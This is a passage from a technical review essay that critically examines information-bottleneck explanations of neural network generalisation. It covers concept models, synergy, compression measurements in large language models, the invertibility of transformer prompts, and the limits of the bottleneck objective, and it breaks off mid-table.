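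The layer did change, however. They compared its activations for the most and least memorised examples, and both the distances and the angles between the two groups were less than half as large with the penalty. This is geometric compression, but they don't report how much information the layer kept about the input. They also don't compare the two methods' training scores, so we can't tell whether the networks fitted the data equally well.

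The comparisons do not separate the bottleneck from simpler explanations. Wang and colleagues compared their method with the original model, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on a reduced dataset. Removing the most memorised 10% of examples, with no penalty on information, also raised the single-attempt score substantially. They did not test noise alone, stronger dropout or stronger weight decay. They also searched for good values of the two penalty settings, but list one fixed configuration for ordinary fine-tuning. The results favour their training method as a whole over the alternatives they tried.

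### A penalty on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that first predicts features people can name, called concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. The "bottleneck" is the layer of concepts, and the model need not include any penalty on information. The concept activations often carry additional details about the image, a problem known as leakage. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce leakage by penalising the information the concept layer carries about the input.

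They added the penalty to six kinds of concept model. One version estimates the input information directly and the other uses a bound. For a standard design that trains concepts and classes together, the accuracy on new images was as follows.

| Dataset | No penalty | Penalty from a bound | Penalty from an estimate | Classifier without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 91.9% |
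| 50 animal species | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| 32 everyday classes | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

Leakage fell in this design too. On the birds, a score for how much each concept's activation reveals about other concepts dropped from 4.7 to 2.0. When the researchers replaced groups of predicted concepts with the correct ones, the models with a penalty also reached higher accuracy on average. These are good reasons to use the method, although on the animals several designs were slightly less accurate with a penalty.

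If compression caused the gains, changing the strength of the penalty should change the results. Galliamov and colleagues tried six strengths between 0.1 and 0.9. With the version that estimates input information, accuracy on the birds stayed between 72.4% and 72.9%, and they call the comparison inconclusive. That half-point range is much smaller than the improvement over the plain model, which was at least 1.6 percentage points for every penalised model.

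Besides the penalty, that step added new layers that output a mean and a standard deviation for each concept, and random noise in the concept activations. To isolate the penalty's effect, we would need a model with these layers and noise but a penalty of zero, which the researchers don't report. In the version based on a bound, the strength β enters only as a factor of 1 − β on the concept part of the loss. Raising β therefore gives more weight to predicting the class relative to predicting the concepts, and engineers can change that balance without any theory of information. Longer training also mattered more than the penalty. Going from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data raised the plain model from 70.8% to 79.5% on the birds, and the penalties then added 1.1 to 1.5 points.

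The information measurements are even harder to reconcile with a simple account. The penalty reduced input information in one design, as intended, but increased it in the standard design, even though accuracy improved and leakage fell there. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the model without the penalty compresses too much and loses useful features, while the penalty removes only irrelevant detail.

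A model can keep more information about its input while keeping less that is superfluous, if the predictive part grows by more than the superfluous part shrinks. We could check for this by subtracting label information from input information in each model, but the difference is not reported. Without that check, the theory can accommodate either result, because we can say that a better model has compressed well if it keeps less information and has avoided compressing too much if it keeps more.

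They also give a theorem that the penalty should improve a guarantee on the error. It relies on their version of a result from Achille and Soatto, that input information cannot exceed the information in the weights about the training set. This is false in general, because the weights of an untrained network contain no information about the training set, yet its activations can reveal a great deal about an image. Achille and Soatto derived their result for noisy weights. The theorem also requires the penalty to be weak enough. With the 4,796 training photographs of birds, β must be below about 0.002, but the experiments used 0.5. The theorem therefore does not explain the gains in the table.

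### Information that needs several inputs together

Another approach keeps the idea of compression but changes what it measures. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, base their version on synergy, the information that several features provide together but not separately. They define it as

I(all features; Y) − average over features of [I(all the other features; Y) + I(that feature; Y)].

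Suppose, for the four pictures, that the label is "yes" for a red circle or a blue square and "no" for the other two. Neither shape nor colour alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If the label is the shape, the synergy is 0. The generalised objective rewards correct predictions and penalises information available from single features or from all features but one.

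Westphal and colleagues trained image classifiers of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, on CIFAR-10, randomly cropping and flipping the photographs during training. They then used a second network to predict each classifier's outputs from the original photographs, without giving it the crop or flip. They used its errors to estimate synergy, which is how far the outputs depended on the photograph and the random change in combination. Classifiers with more synergy tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.79.

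The researchers varied depth, which changes the number of weights, the ease of training and much else along with synergy. They did not vary synergy while holding depth constant. Their theoretical reason for expecting the correlation is also doubtful. They argue that a synergistic function shares little information with the noise, and so changes little when the noise changes. A counterexample is a function that reports whether a picture is a circle, but reverses its answer whenever a coin lands heads. Its output is independent of the coin alone, yet changes whenever the coin does. The function has the highest possible synergy with the noise, which here is the coin, but is useless for recognising circles unless we can see the coin.

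The new theory's complexity term fell late in training with five activation functions, including ReLU, while the standard measurement fell only with tanh. However, Westphal and colleagues calculate this term from the network's inputs, outputs and correct labels, without using the hidden layers, so a fall in it can't show that a hidden layer lost information.

This also limits what the theory can explain about our two networks. If both label every training photograph correctly, their outputs on those photographs are identical, and so are their complexity terms. The theorem connecting the new objective to the original bottleneck assumes this situation. The terms could differ on new photographs, but there they depend partly on how many each network labels correctly, which is what we wanted to explain.

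### A recurrent network with a narrow layer

*Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim that a bottleneck is necessary. Its network predicts the next step of a system that changes over time, such as the Lorenz attractor, a simple set of equations with chaotic behaviour. Three numbers describe each system's state, but the network sees them only after a random rotation into ten dimensions, with some noise added. The network trains on three systems and is then tested on new rotations of them and on three unseen systems.

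The input enters a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units whose weights stay fixed. A trainable linear layer, the bottleneck, reduces the 500 activations to a few numbers, and a linear readout turns those into a prediction. The network predicted both new rotations and new systems when it had the bottleneck, but failed on both tests without it, despite fitting the training data.

Removing the bottleneck removes gradual learning as well as the limit on how much information can pass through. The bottleneck is the only layer that learns by backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how each weight affects the error. The readout learns by ridge regression, a direct linear fit that discourages large weights.

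The effect of the layer's width suggests that this second change mattered more. Narrower layers did worse, and the error was lowest when the layer had ten units, as many as the input has dimensions. But the prediction also has ten numbers, and any linear map from 500 numbers to ten can be split into a step from 500 to ten and another from ten to ten. A ten-unit layer can therefore still produce every prediction the readout could have made alone. Its advantage must come from the weights that training produced, not from a limit on what the network could compute. Training may still have found a compact representation, since Rajpal and Goodman report that the activations varied mainly in about three dimensions, but the layer's width did not force it to do so.

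They propose causal emergence as a sign of a good representation. To calculate it, they reduce the bottleneck's activations to three numbers and measure how much information these give about their own next values. They then subtract the sum of the information that each of the 500 reservoir units gives about those values. Causal emergence fell and then rose during training, while the error fell throughout. Errors were lower when the representation predicted its own future better and, at a given level of that predictability, when its future was harder to predict from single units.

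This is a correlation across trained networks, and part of it is expected because the task is to predict the next step, so a representation that predicts its own next step is close to doing the task. Rajpal and Goodman did not change emergence directly, and they say it is unclear whether generalisation requires it. They found a similar fall and rise in models fitted to brain recordings from eight rats learning a maze, but that experiment did not establish a link with generalisation either.

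They also calculated the bottleneck objective during training and found that it rose, then fell. But the three summary numbers are an exact linear function of the reservoir's activations, so their mutual information with the activations is infinite. Their formula, which is for normally distributed variables, therefore divides by zero. Any finite value must come from rounding error or an adjustment to the calculation, so the curve is weak evidence of compression.

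### Does a useful penalty support the theory?

A defender of the bottleneck can reply that these standards are too strict. The theory led people to try a penalty that nobody would have chosen without it, and the penalty improved results on birds, everyday objects and computer code. These successes should count in the theory's favour, even if each experiment lacks a control.

The gains from training with a bottleneck penalty count in favour of the normative claim that good representations keep relevant information and little else. How much they count depends on how likely the same gains would have been if the theory were wrong. Noise, dropout and weight decay often improve generalisation, and engineers relied on them before anyone used the bottleneck to explain networks. A penalty that adds noise and shrinks activations would probably help in some cases even if the amount of information kept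 about the input didn't matter. The results would be more surprising, and so better evidence, if measured information had fallen and accuracy had risen together as the penalty got stronger, or if the penalty had outperformed equally well-tuned noise.

We learn less from the successes about why ordinary networks generalise. Aspirin relieves headaches, but it is not the reason most people don't have one. Similarly, a penalty could improve a network by compressing it even if networks without the penalty do well for different reasons. A well-controlled experiment would show that compression can improve generalisation. To explain our original pair of networks, we would still have to find that they differ in compression and that the difference is large enough to account for the gap of ten percentage points between them.

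## Language models as lossy compressors, and the proof that they lose nothing

Most of the networks discussed so far were image classifiers, and many were tiny. Large language models are far bigger, and they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training compresses text almost as well as the information bottleneck allows. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that models of the same general design give different prompts different representations, so they lose no information about the prompt. Both results can hold because they concern different properties of a representation.

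### Measuring a layer with 100 directions

The largest model that Conklin and colleagues followed through training, OLMo 2 32B, has 64 layers, each with 5,120 numbers for every token. Sorting each number into one of 50 bins would take about 50 times as much memory as the activations themselves. They instead used soft entropy, an estimator from Conklin's earlier work, which handles a layer in five steps:

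1. Divide each token's list of activations by its length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random directions and calculate the cosine between the activations and each one. The cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.
3. Turn the 100 cosines into 100 positive shares that add up to one. The softmax function does this, and gives most of the total to the closest directions.
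4. Average the shares over all the tokens in a sample of text.
5. Calculate the entropy of the averaged shares and divide it by log 100, the largest possible value.

The result lies between 0 and 1, and its average over all layers is the entropy of the model. To find the input information, the researchers repeat the last two steps for each group of activations with the same input token. They then average the groups' entropies, weighting each by how common its token is, and subtract this average from the total entropy.

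We can follow the calculation with two directions and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "the". Suppose every "cat" has shares of 0.95 and 0.05, and every "the" has the reverse. The average shares are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy within each group is 0.29 bits, so the input information is the difference, 0.71 bits. If training moves the groups closer together, to shares of 0.6 and 0.4 for "cat" and the reverse for "the", the input information falls to 0.03 bits. But anyone who sees the exact shares can still tell the two tokens apart every time.

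In effect, the estimator picks one of the 100 directions at random according to the shares, then measures how much that pick reveals about the token. The result cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, however many numbers the layer contains. The resolution depends on a softmax setting called the temperature, which the researchers adjust to each model's width so that wide and narrow models are comparable. With 5,120 numbers per token, raising a direction's cosine by only 0.014 multiplies its share by about 20. Like the noise and bins in earlier experiments, this blurring occurs only in the measurement. Conklin and colleagues claim only to estimate a value for one sample of text that they can compare across models, not a model's true entropy.

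A language model's input is all the text so far, and most long passages occur only once, so there are no repeated inputs to group. The researchers therefore label each activation by the most recent tokens, an approach related to back-off in older language models. In "the cat sat on the mat", the activation at "sat" has the input label "sat" at the token level, "cat sat" at the bigram level and "the cat sat" at the trigram level. The target Y is the text that follows, with labels of the same width: "on", "on the" and "on the mat". Y extends past the next token because, during training, errors in later predictions also change how the model represents earlier tokens. The widest labels they tried are four tokens long (quadgrams), and so few of these recur that the estimates are unreliable.

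### Two phases in large models

The developers of OLMo 2 published many intermediate versions of their models, so researchers can trace each model's path across the information plane during training. Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 passages from C4, a broad crawl of the web, through each version. In the model with 7 billion weights, the representations first expanded and label information rose. Then, as the model's prediction loss began to level off, input information started a slow fall that lasted for most of the remaining training, while label information held steady. The 32-billion-weight model followed much the same path. This pattern resembles the fitting and compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported for tiny networks. It persisted with 50 random directions instead of 100 and with two other collections of text.

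With the wider trigram and quadgram labels, however, label information fell along with input information. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the two are hard to separate in language, because the text before a given point and the text after it come from the same source. That may be right, but a fall in both fits less well with the 2015 theory, which predicted that networks would discard irrelevant detail and keep what they need for prediction.

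The 1-billion-weight model expanded too, but afterwards it oscillated and drifted away from the line that the researchers treat as optimal. They suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress so much text. Other model families complicate this, as the approximate amount of training text per weight shows:

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
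| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compressing |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,000 | Drifting away from the line |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Not approaching the line |

In the Pythia family, the smaller model compresses and the larger one does not. Conklin and colleagues explain that the larger model has seen too little text to finish expanding, while the smaller one has only a modest amount to compress. This is plausible, but the explanation came after the results, and because it allows both large and small models to fail to compress, it could fit many patterns. These models also differ in their data and training methods. A proper test would involve predicting which runs will compress, then training one design at several sizes on several amounts of text.

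*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* (2025) reports that a language model went through repeated cycles during training instead of a single switch. It compares the weight change that would lower the prediction loss with the one that would lower an estimate of the entropy of the model's representations. During training, these two changes alternated between agreeing and conflicting. A training method that deliberately alternated between the two goals lowered both the entropy and the prediction loss. This experiment comes closer to testing whether compression helps than observing an ordinary training run does, although a penalty on entropy may help for other reasons, as with the penalties on image classifiers.

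### A line that is not the frontier

Conklin and colleagues score each model by dividing its label information by its input information, a ratio they call optimality. A model that scores 1 lies on the line where the two are equal, which they use as the bottleneck bound. They acknowledge that the true frontier generally lies below this line. They could compute a frontier numerically for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, but the calculation stopped converging for larger ones. They assume that the frontier follows the line until a representation has captured all the information that the input and the label share. They note that trained models stay far short of that point. The highest token-level input information they found was 0.15 on their scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit out of a possible 6.6.

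The assumption matters when the input does not fully determine the target. Suppose, in the four-picture task, that the label is the shape but one label in ten is wrong at random. A code that records only the shape carries 1 bit of information about the input but only 0.53 bits about the label. Noisier codes that keep less about the shape can carry slightly more label information per bit of input information, but the ratio cannot exceed 0.64. Even a perfect solution to the bottleneck problem would look far from optimal on this score. The next word of a text is also seldom certain, so a low ratio could reflect the unpredictability of language as much as waste in the model.

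Back-off creates a further problem at the token level. The data processing inequality guarantees that label information cannot exceed input information only if X includes everything that T depends on. A language model's activations depend on the whole preceding text, but the token-level X is just the current token. For example, suppose two independent coin flips decide the first two tokens of a text, and every later token repeats the one two places earlier. A representation that holds only the previous token gives no information about the current token but fully determines the next one. It lies above the token-level line, so that line is a convenient reference and not a limit.

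Longer labels cause the opposite problem. If every trigram in the sample occurred only once, each group would contain a single activation, whether we grouped by the preceding or the following text. The two calculations would then give the same answer, and every model, even an untrained one, would score exactly 1. Real trigrams do recur, so the effect is only partial, but it pushes scores towards 1 as the labels get longer, and Conklin and colleagues find their higher scores with these longer labels. They consider the trigram estimates reliable because these settle by about 5,000 passages, but a value that came mostly from one-off trigrams would settle too. This problem cannot by itself explain why the scores changed during training, because the text and its labels were the same at every stage.

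When both variables come from the same text, a representation can also easily get close to the line without predicting well. The words before and after a given point usually share a language, topic and style. A representation that recorded only whether a passage was in French would have almost equal input and label information, and so score close to 1, but it would be nearly useless for choosing the next word. In image classification, it would be harder to get a high ratio without predicting well, because the pixels and the class are different kinds of thing.

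The measured paths still show something about what training does to a language model. In the larger OLMo 2 models, activations for different current tokens became harder to tell apart at this resolution, while those for different next tokens did not. But Conklin and colleagues call the result an optimal compression of the internet, and that claim requires a comparison with a frontier that they could not compute.

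### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished open-weight models from six families. They averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, which cover expert knowledge, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, several kinds of reasoning, and instruction following. The table shows how well each measurement matches the models' ranking by average score. The first three measurements use web text at the token level, and the last uses a separate collection of responses that people had rated.

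| Measurement | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Input information | −0.38 |
| Label information | 0.08 |
| Label information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The ratio is related to the benchmark scores even though the web text had no special connection with the benchmarks. Label information alone is not, which is odd because the theory uses it to measure how much a representation reveals about the target. Better models differ mainly in having less information about the current token. They also devote a larger share of their information to the tokens just before it. This makes sense because a model that understands "bank" in context needs to represent more than that word.

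Preference information has the strongest correlation, but it is not a measure of compression. The researchers took pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which human raters had preferred, and estimated how much a model's activations reveal about whether it is reading the preferred one. In Tulu, the dataset they used, the preferred response is often the more correct or relevant one. A model whose activations separate good answers from bad ones will probably do well on tests that require good answers, whether or not it compresses. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the data may explain much of this correlation.

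Results on individual benchmarks limit what compression can explain. The ratio predicted performance in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like word counts and formatting. Its correlation with IFEval performance was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for preference information.

Model size could explain the correlation, since larger models tend to score higher and, in the OLMo 2 family, also compress more. Conklin and colleagues therefore also calculated partial correlations that control for the number of weights. This is a sensible check, but models also differ in the quantity and quality of their training text and in the training that follows the main run, which can affect both scores and representations. The 47 models are not independent cases either, because models from one family usually share data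 and methods, so the significance levels probably overstate the evidence.

This correlation is weak evidence that compression explains why one network outperforms another, because the models differ in many ways and nobody changed compression while holding the rest fixed. Conklin and colleagues propose a use that would give a better test. The measurement needs only a single pass through the model, so engineers could use the ratio to decide when to stop training or which version to keep. If versions chosen this way did better than versions chosen by prediction loss alone, the ratio would provide information that prediction loss doesn't. They leave this to future work.

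Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, extends the idea to post-training, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In bottleneck terms, post-training changes the target Y from the next token to human preference, and information that is useful only for continuing raw text "gets pushed out". The measurements support only part of this. Post-trained Llama and Gemma 3 models had more preference information than their versions before post-training, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern. Input information hardly changed. If post-training pushed out much of the old information, we would expect input information to fall, unless something else replaced what was lost.

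### Why two prompts never collide

Nikolaou and colleagues study decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token using only the activations at the last token of the prompt. A collision would be a pair of different prompts with exactly the same activations at the last token.

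An earlier argument for injective networks concerned a single layer with random weights. A transformer is harder to analyse because it contains operations that can merge different inputs, such as rescaling a list of activations to a standard size. Its weights are also trained, and training might move them to exactly the values that cause collisions. The proof addresses both difficulties in three stages.

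The proof begins by showing that a transformer is a real-analytic function of its weights, meaning that near any point it can be written exactly as an infinite polynomial. Addition, multiplication, division by a nonzero number, and exponentials all have this property, and so does any chain of them. The standard parts of a transformer are such chains if the activation function is smooth, like tanh or the widely used GELU. ReLU does not qualify because it has a corner at zero.

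The proof next takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts therefore rules out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can switch off the rest of the network so that the last activations copy the final token's code. If they differ only earlier, we can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ. So weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of making these two prompts collide. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the probability of any collision among them is also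 zero.

The last stage of the proof concerns training. A step of gradient descent moves every possible setting of the weights to a new one. It can stretch, bend and shrink regions of weight space, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that it cannot flatten a region with volume into one with none. So after any fixed number of steps, the weights still have zero probability of producing a collision. This holds for step sizes between 0 and 1 and for any choice of training batches.

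The theorem guarantees that different prompts produce different activations, but it sets no lower limit on how close those activations can get. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and one prompt gives the activation w while another gives w². The activations are equal only if w is exactly 0 or 1, which a random starting weight will not be. If training then halves the distance between w and 1 at each step, w never reaches 1, and the activations never become equal. But after 20 steps that distance is less than a millionth of what it was, and the activations are practically the same.

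The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Suppose a model stores the last token's state as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so that each token takes 17 bits to specify. Once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Most of those prompts are gibberish, so this need not affect any text that people write, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

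Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token activations for all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They counted two activations as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and found no collisions in six language models. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart, and in the last layer 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

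They repeated the first test on models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, and still found none. But rounding the weights changes which function the network computes while still letting the activations vary finely, so this test does not show whether prompts would stay distinct in a network that passed on only coarse values.

### Recovering the text

If no two prompts produce the same activations, it should be possible to recover the text from the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. For the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed activations. With the first token known, it does the same for the second, and so on. At worst it has to try the whole vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to pick promising candidates.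 On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the small GPT-2 model in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a related method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* to recover up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from the same model.

Because SIPIT can recover a prompt from a model's activations, a company that stores those activations is in effect storing its users' text. SIPIT's results are weaker evidence about what one token's activations contain, because it uses a separate list of activations for each token and so has to identify only one more token at each step. The theorem implies that a whole prompt can in principle be recovered from the last token's activations alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

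Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tried something close to this with small models. He froze the weights of a model trained to predict the next token, then trained a second network to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from the last token's final activations. The second network got about 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% when the first model was untrained. It got 33.5% when a model of the same design had been trained to reproduce its input, so the method can recover much more when the representation allows it.

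Badger accepts that practically every model gives distinct representations to the texts in any real dataset, but he argues that we can't necessarily recover a text from its representation with a reasonable amount of computing. A model that predicts the next token usually needs only a few of the previous ones, so training does little to keep the others in a form that is easy to read. The comparison with the untrained model gives no evidence of forgetting, since training for prediction didn't make the text harder to recover. But both figures may be close to what the second network could achieve by guessing common tokens, in which case little of the text was recoverable even before training.

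### Distinct prompts in crowded directions

As in any injective network, the exact mutual information between a finite set of prompts and the last-token activations stays the same throughout training, so it cannot show a compression phase. In the OLMo 2 models, the information that remains after the estimator blurs each layer into 100 directions fell. In the example of "cat" and "the", it dropped from 0.71 bits to 0.03 while the two tokens remained perfectly distinguishable. *Learning is Forgetting* therefore describes a kind of geometric compression and does not contradict the proof.

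Conklin and colleagues also divide out the length of each list of activations, while Nikolaou and colleagues include it in their distances. Two prompts whose activations point the same way but differ in length are therefore identical by Conklin's measure and distinct by Nikolaou's. If all of a layer's activations became ten times longer, every distance would grow tenfold and the soft entropy would stay the same. So the growing distances between prompts in deeper layers are not evidence against compression as Conklin and colleagues measure it.

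Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if someone fails to find a piece of information in a model's activations, the information is still there. That is correct for exact activations, but it reveals little about what the model has learned, because by the same reasoning an untrained transformer with random weights contains everything about a prompt, including the answer to any question that the prompt settles. It matters more whether later layers, or a probe of moderate size, can extract the information.

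Another theorem in the same paper suggests a way to connect the two approaches. SIPIT still recovers the prompt from noisy activations if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations for any two candidate tokens. That distance is therefore a measure of how much noise a model's representation of its input can tolerate. Measuring it alongside the soft entropy at each stage of OLMo 2's training would show whether the representation tolerates less noise as input information falls. If the tolerance, relative to the typical size of the activations, stayed the same or grew, "forgetting" would be a misleading name for what the soft entropy measures.

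### What fine-tuning writes into the weights

Conklin's essay begins with a different kind of compression, that of training data into a model's weights. A model is trained on tens of terabytes of text but occupies only gigabytes, so it can't have stored all that text. The soft entropy, by contrast, concerns the activations that a trained model produces when it processes a new passage. Injectivity has no bearing on how much of its training data a model retains, because a model could give every prompt distinct activations and still have lost most of that data. It could also retain most of the data while giving some prompts the same activations.

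*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway et al., 2026) proposes a measure of how much usable structure fine-tuning takes from a dataset and writes into a model's parameters. This measure, excess description length, is the number of bits needed to encode the training labels as the model learns, minus the number needed with the finished model. It is related to the prequential regret in Yang and colleagues' work.

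Suppose we fine-tune a model on 1,000 questions, and the finished model needs 0.3 bits per answer, or 300 bits in all. If the model started at 0.5 bits per answer and improved quickly, the total over training might be 320 bits, an excess of 20. If it started at 3 bits per answer and improved slowly, the total might be 1,500 bits, an excess of 1,200. In the first case the fine-tuning probably brought out an ability the model already had, while in the second the model had much more to learn. This distinction matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because an ability that takes only a few bits to bring out was, for practical purposes, already present. Randomly assigned labels should give an excess close to zero, because they contain no rule that would help with new examples.

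## What the bottleneck leaves undetermined about a representation

So far we have asked how well the layers of trained networks fit the theory. A harder test is whether we could use the bottleneck to predict what the hidden layers will represent before training begins, given the data, labels, objective, architecture and optimiser.

The information bottleneck method describes a representation by two numbers, how much information it carries about the input and how much it carries about the label. It ranks two representations equally if they have the same numbers, however different they are in other ways. Such ties are common and important, so the method can't predict which representation a training run will produce.

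### Neat codes and scrambled codes

Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one recoding. A layer could encrypt each photograph with a secret key and keep all its information about the input and the label, although no practical classifier could find the label in the result.

In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) want a classifier's representation to be informative about the label and free of irrelevant detail. They also want a simple rule to be enough to read off the label, and small disturbances of the input to have little effect. The bottleneck objective has no term for simplicity or robustness.

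In one example, the inputs come from four separate regions along a line, alternating between two classes. One network sends both regions of a class to the same side of 0.5, so a single threshold classifies every input correctly. A second network scores the same on the bottleneck objective, but its output puts one region from each class on each side of 0.5, so the same threshold gives no information about the label.

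A second example concerns robustness. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. In one class, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ is close to 0. In the other, x₁ is close to 0 and x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1. A unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ separates the classes at a threshold of 0.5, and a unit that outputs x₂ alone separates them at 0.25. Once thresholded, the two units give the same outputs on these inputs, so they tie on the bottleneck objective. But suppose noise moves an input of the second class to x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.4. Both units then output 0.4, which is below the first unit's threshold but above the second's, so only the second unit still classifies the input correctly.

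Amjad and Geiger also describe two networks that give identical outputs for every input that can occur and differ only on inputs that cannot. One network's output changes gradually between the regions where inputs occur, while the other's jumps just outside them, so a small disturbance to an input can change that output sharply. Because the two networks have the same T on the data, no measurement of T on those data could distinguish them, whether or not it used information theory.

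Amjad and Geiger propose several remedies. We could measure information in the network's final decision instead of in its activations. In the example with four regions, the neat network's decision has 1 bit of label information and the scrambled network's has none. However, a yes-or-no decision can hold at most 1 bit about the input, so the penalty on input information has little effect, and the units that output x₁ + x₂ and x₂ still score the same. We could instead add noise to the layer, so that mixing the classes closely together reduces the label information. Or we could replace mutual information with a related quantity that depends on how the activations are arranged.

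The penalty in the variational information bottleneck is a quantity of this kind. In the earlier example, a unit encoded colour with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Doubling every activation doubles the means and the standard deviation but leaves the information about colour unchanged. The penalty, however, rises from 0.82 nats to 2, because the activations lie further from the standard normal distribution. Amjad and Geiger therefore credit the good results of such methods at least partly to these modifications and not to the bottleneck itself. Their remedies all encourage geometric compression, and they suggest that it may be better to reward properties like simplicity and robustness directly.

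### A straight line and a plateau

Even if we ignore how a layer arranges its activations, β does not always determine how much detail a representation keeps. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that it does not when the label is a function of the input, as it is when every photograph has one correct class.

Label information cannot exceed input information or H(Y), the entropy of the label. When the input determines the label, the best representations reach the lower of these two limits. The optimal curve on the information plane therefore rises in a straight line, gaining one bit of label information for each bit of input information, until both equal H(Y), and then stays flat. In the four-picture task, the code that keeps only shape lies at the corner where the curve flattens, with 1 bit each of input and label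 information.

On the sloping part, each additional bit of input information adds exactly one bit of label information. This is why the best code for the four pictures changed abruptly from a constant to the shape code at β = 1. The corner is the best solution for every β above 1, and at β = 1 every point on the slope is equally good. Ordinary training does not penalize input information, which corresponds to an infinite β, so every point on the plateau is equally good. In the four-picture task, those points range from the shape code to a full copy of the picture, which is the range we wanted the method to narrow down.

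Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the input information, which in the notation used here makes the objective I(X;T)² − βI(T;Y). On the sloping part of the curve, where both information terms equal r bits, this is r² − βr, which is lowest at r = β/2. In the four-picture task, a β of 1 now selects the point with 0.5 bits, a β of 1.5 selects the point with 0.75, and any β of 2 or more selects the corner. Each β selects one point on the curve, but choosing a point still doesn't determine the representation.

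For example, a code could record the shape half the time and otherwise leave a blank. It contains 0.5 bits of information about the input and 0.5 bits about the label. This puts it on the curve, since no code with the same input information contains more label information. But it does not provide a coarser way of describing shapes. Kolchinsky and colleagues make the same point about ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include border collies, golden retrievers and teapots. A useful coarse summary might merge the two breeds of dog and keep the teapots separate. For every such summary on the sloping part of the curve, there is another with the same input and label information that copies the label some of the time and outputs a constant the rest of the time.

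They confirmed these results on MNIST with a noisy hidden layer of two units. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: one with no compression, one with a tight cluster for each digit, and one with everything in a single cluster. The squared objective also produced intermediate solutions with six or three clusters. In one solution, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared a third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. Because the ten digits are about equally common, any grouping of eight, one and one carries about 0.92 bits of information about the input and the same amount about the label. There are 45 such groupings, and the objective gives no reason to expect one over another.

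The result also affects the idea that moving to a deeper layer resembles lowering β. If a network makes no errors on its training data, every layer its answers pass through must contain all the label information. Later layers may keep less information about the input than earlier ones, but they cannot lose label information to do so.

When labels are uncertain, the curve can bend, and different values of β can select different points. A defender can point out that many labels are uncertain. For example, people disagree about some photographs, and the 2017 experiment deliberately used a noisy labelling rule. Kolchinsky and colleagues accept this, but they show that their results hold approximately when the inputs nearly determine the labels. The results also hold exactly for any training set in which no input occurs twice.

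### When colour predicts the label too

Colour had nothing to do with the label in the original four-picture task, but in real photographs several features often predict the label at once. Suppose that every circle in the training set is red and every square is blue. A code for shape and a code for colour are then the same variable on the training data, so they score the same on every measure we could compute from that data. They differ when we test them on pictures in which colour and shape are independent.

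If colour matches shape in only 90% of the training pictures, the two no longer carry equal information about the label. The label information in colour falls to 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a probability of 10%.

| Code | Input information | Label information if colour always matches | Label information if colour matches 90% of the time | Accuracy when colour and shape are independent |
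|---|---|---|---|---|
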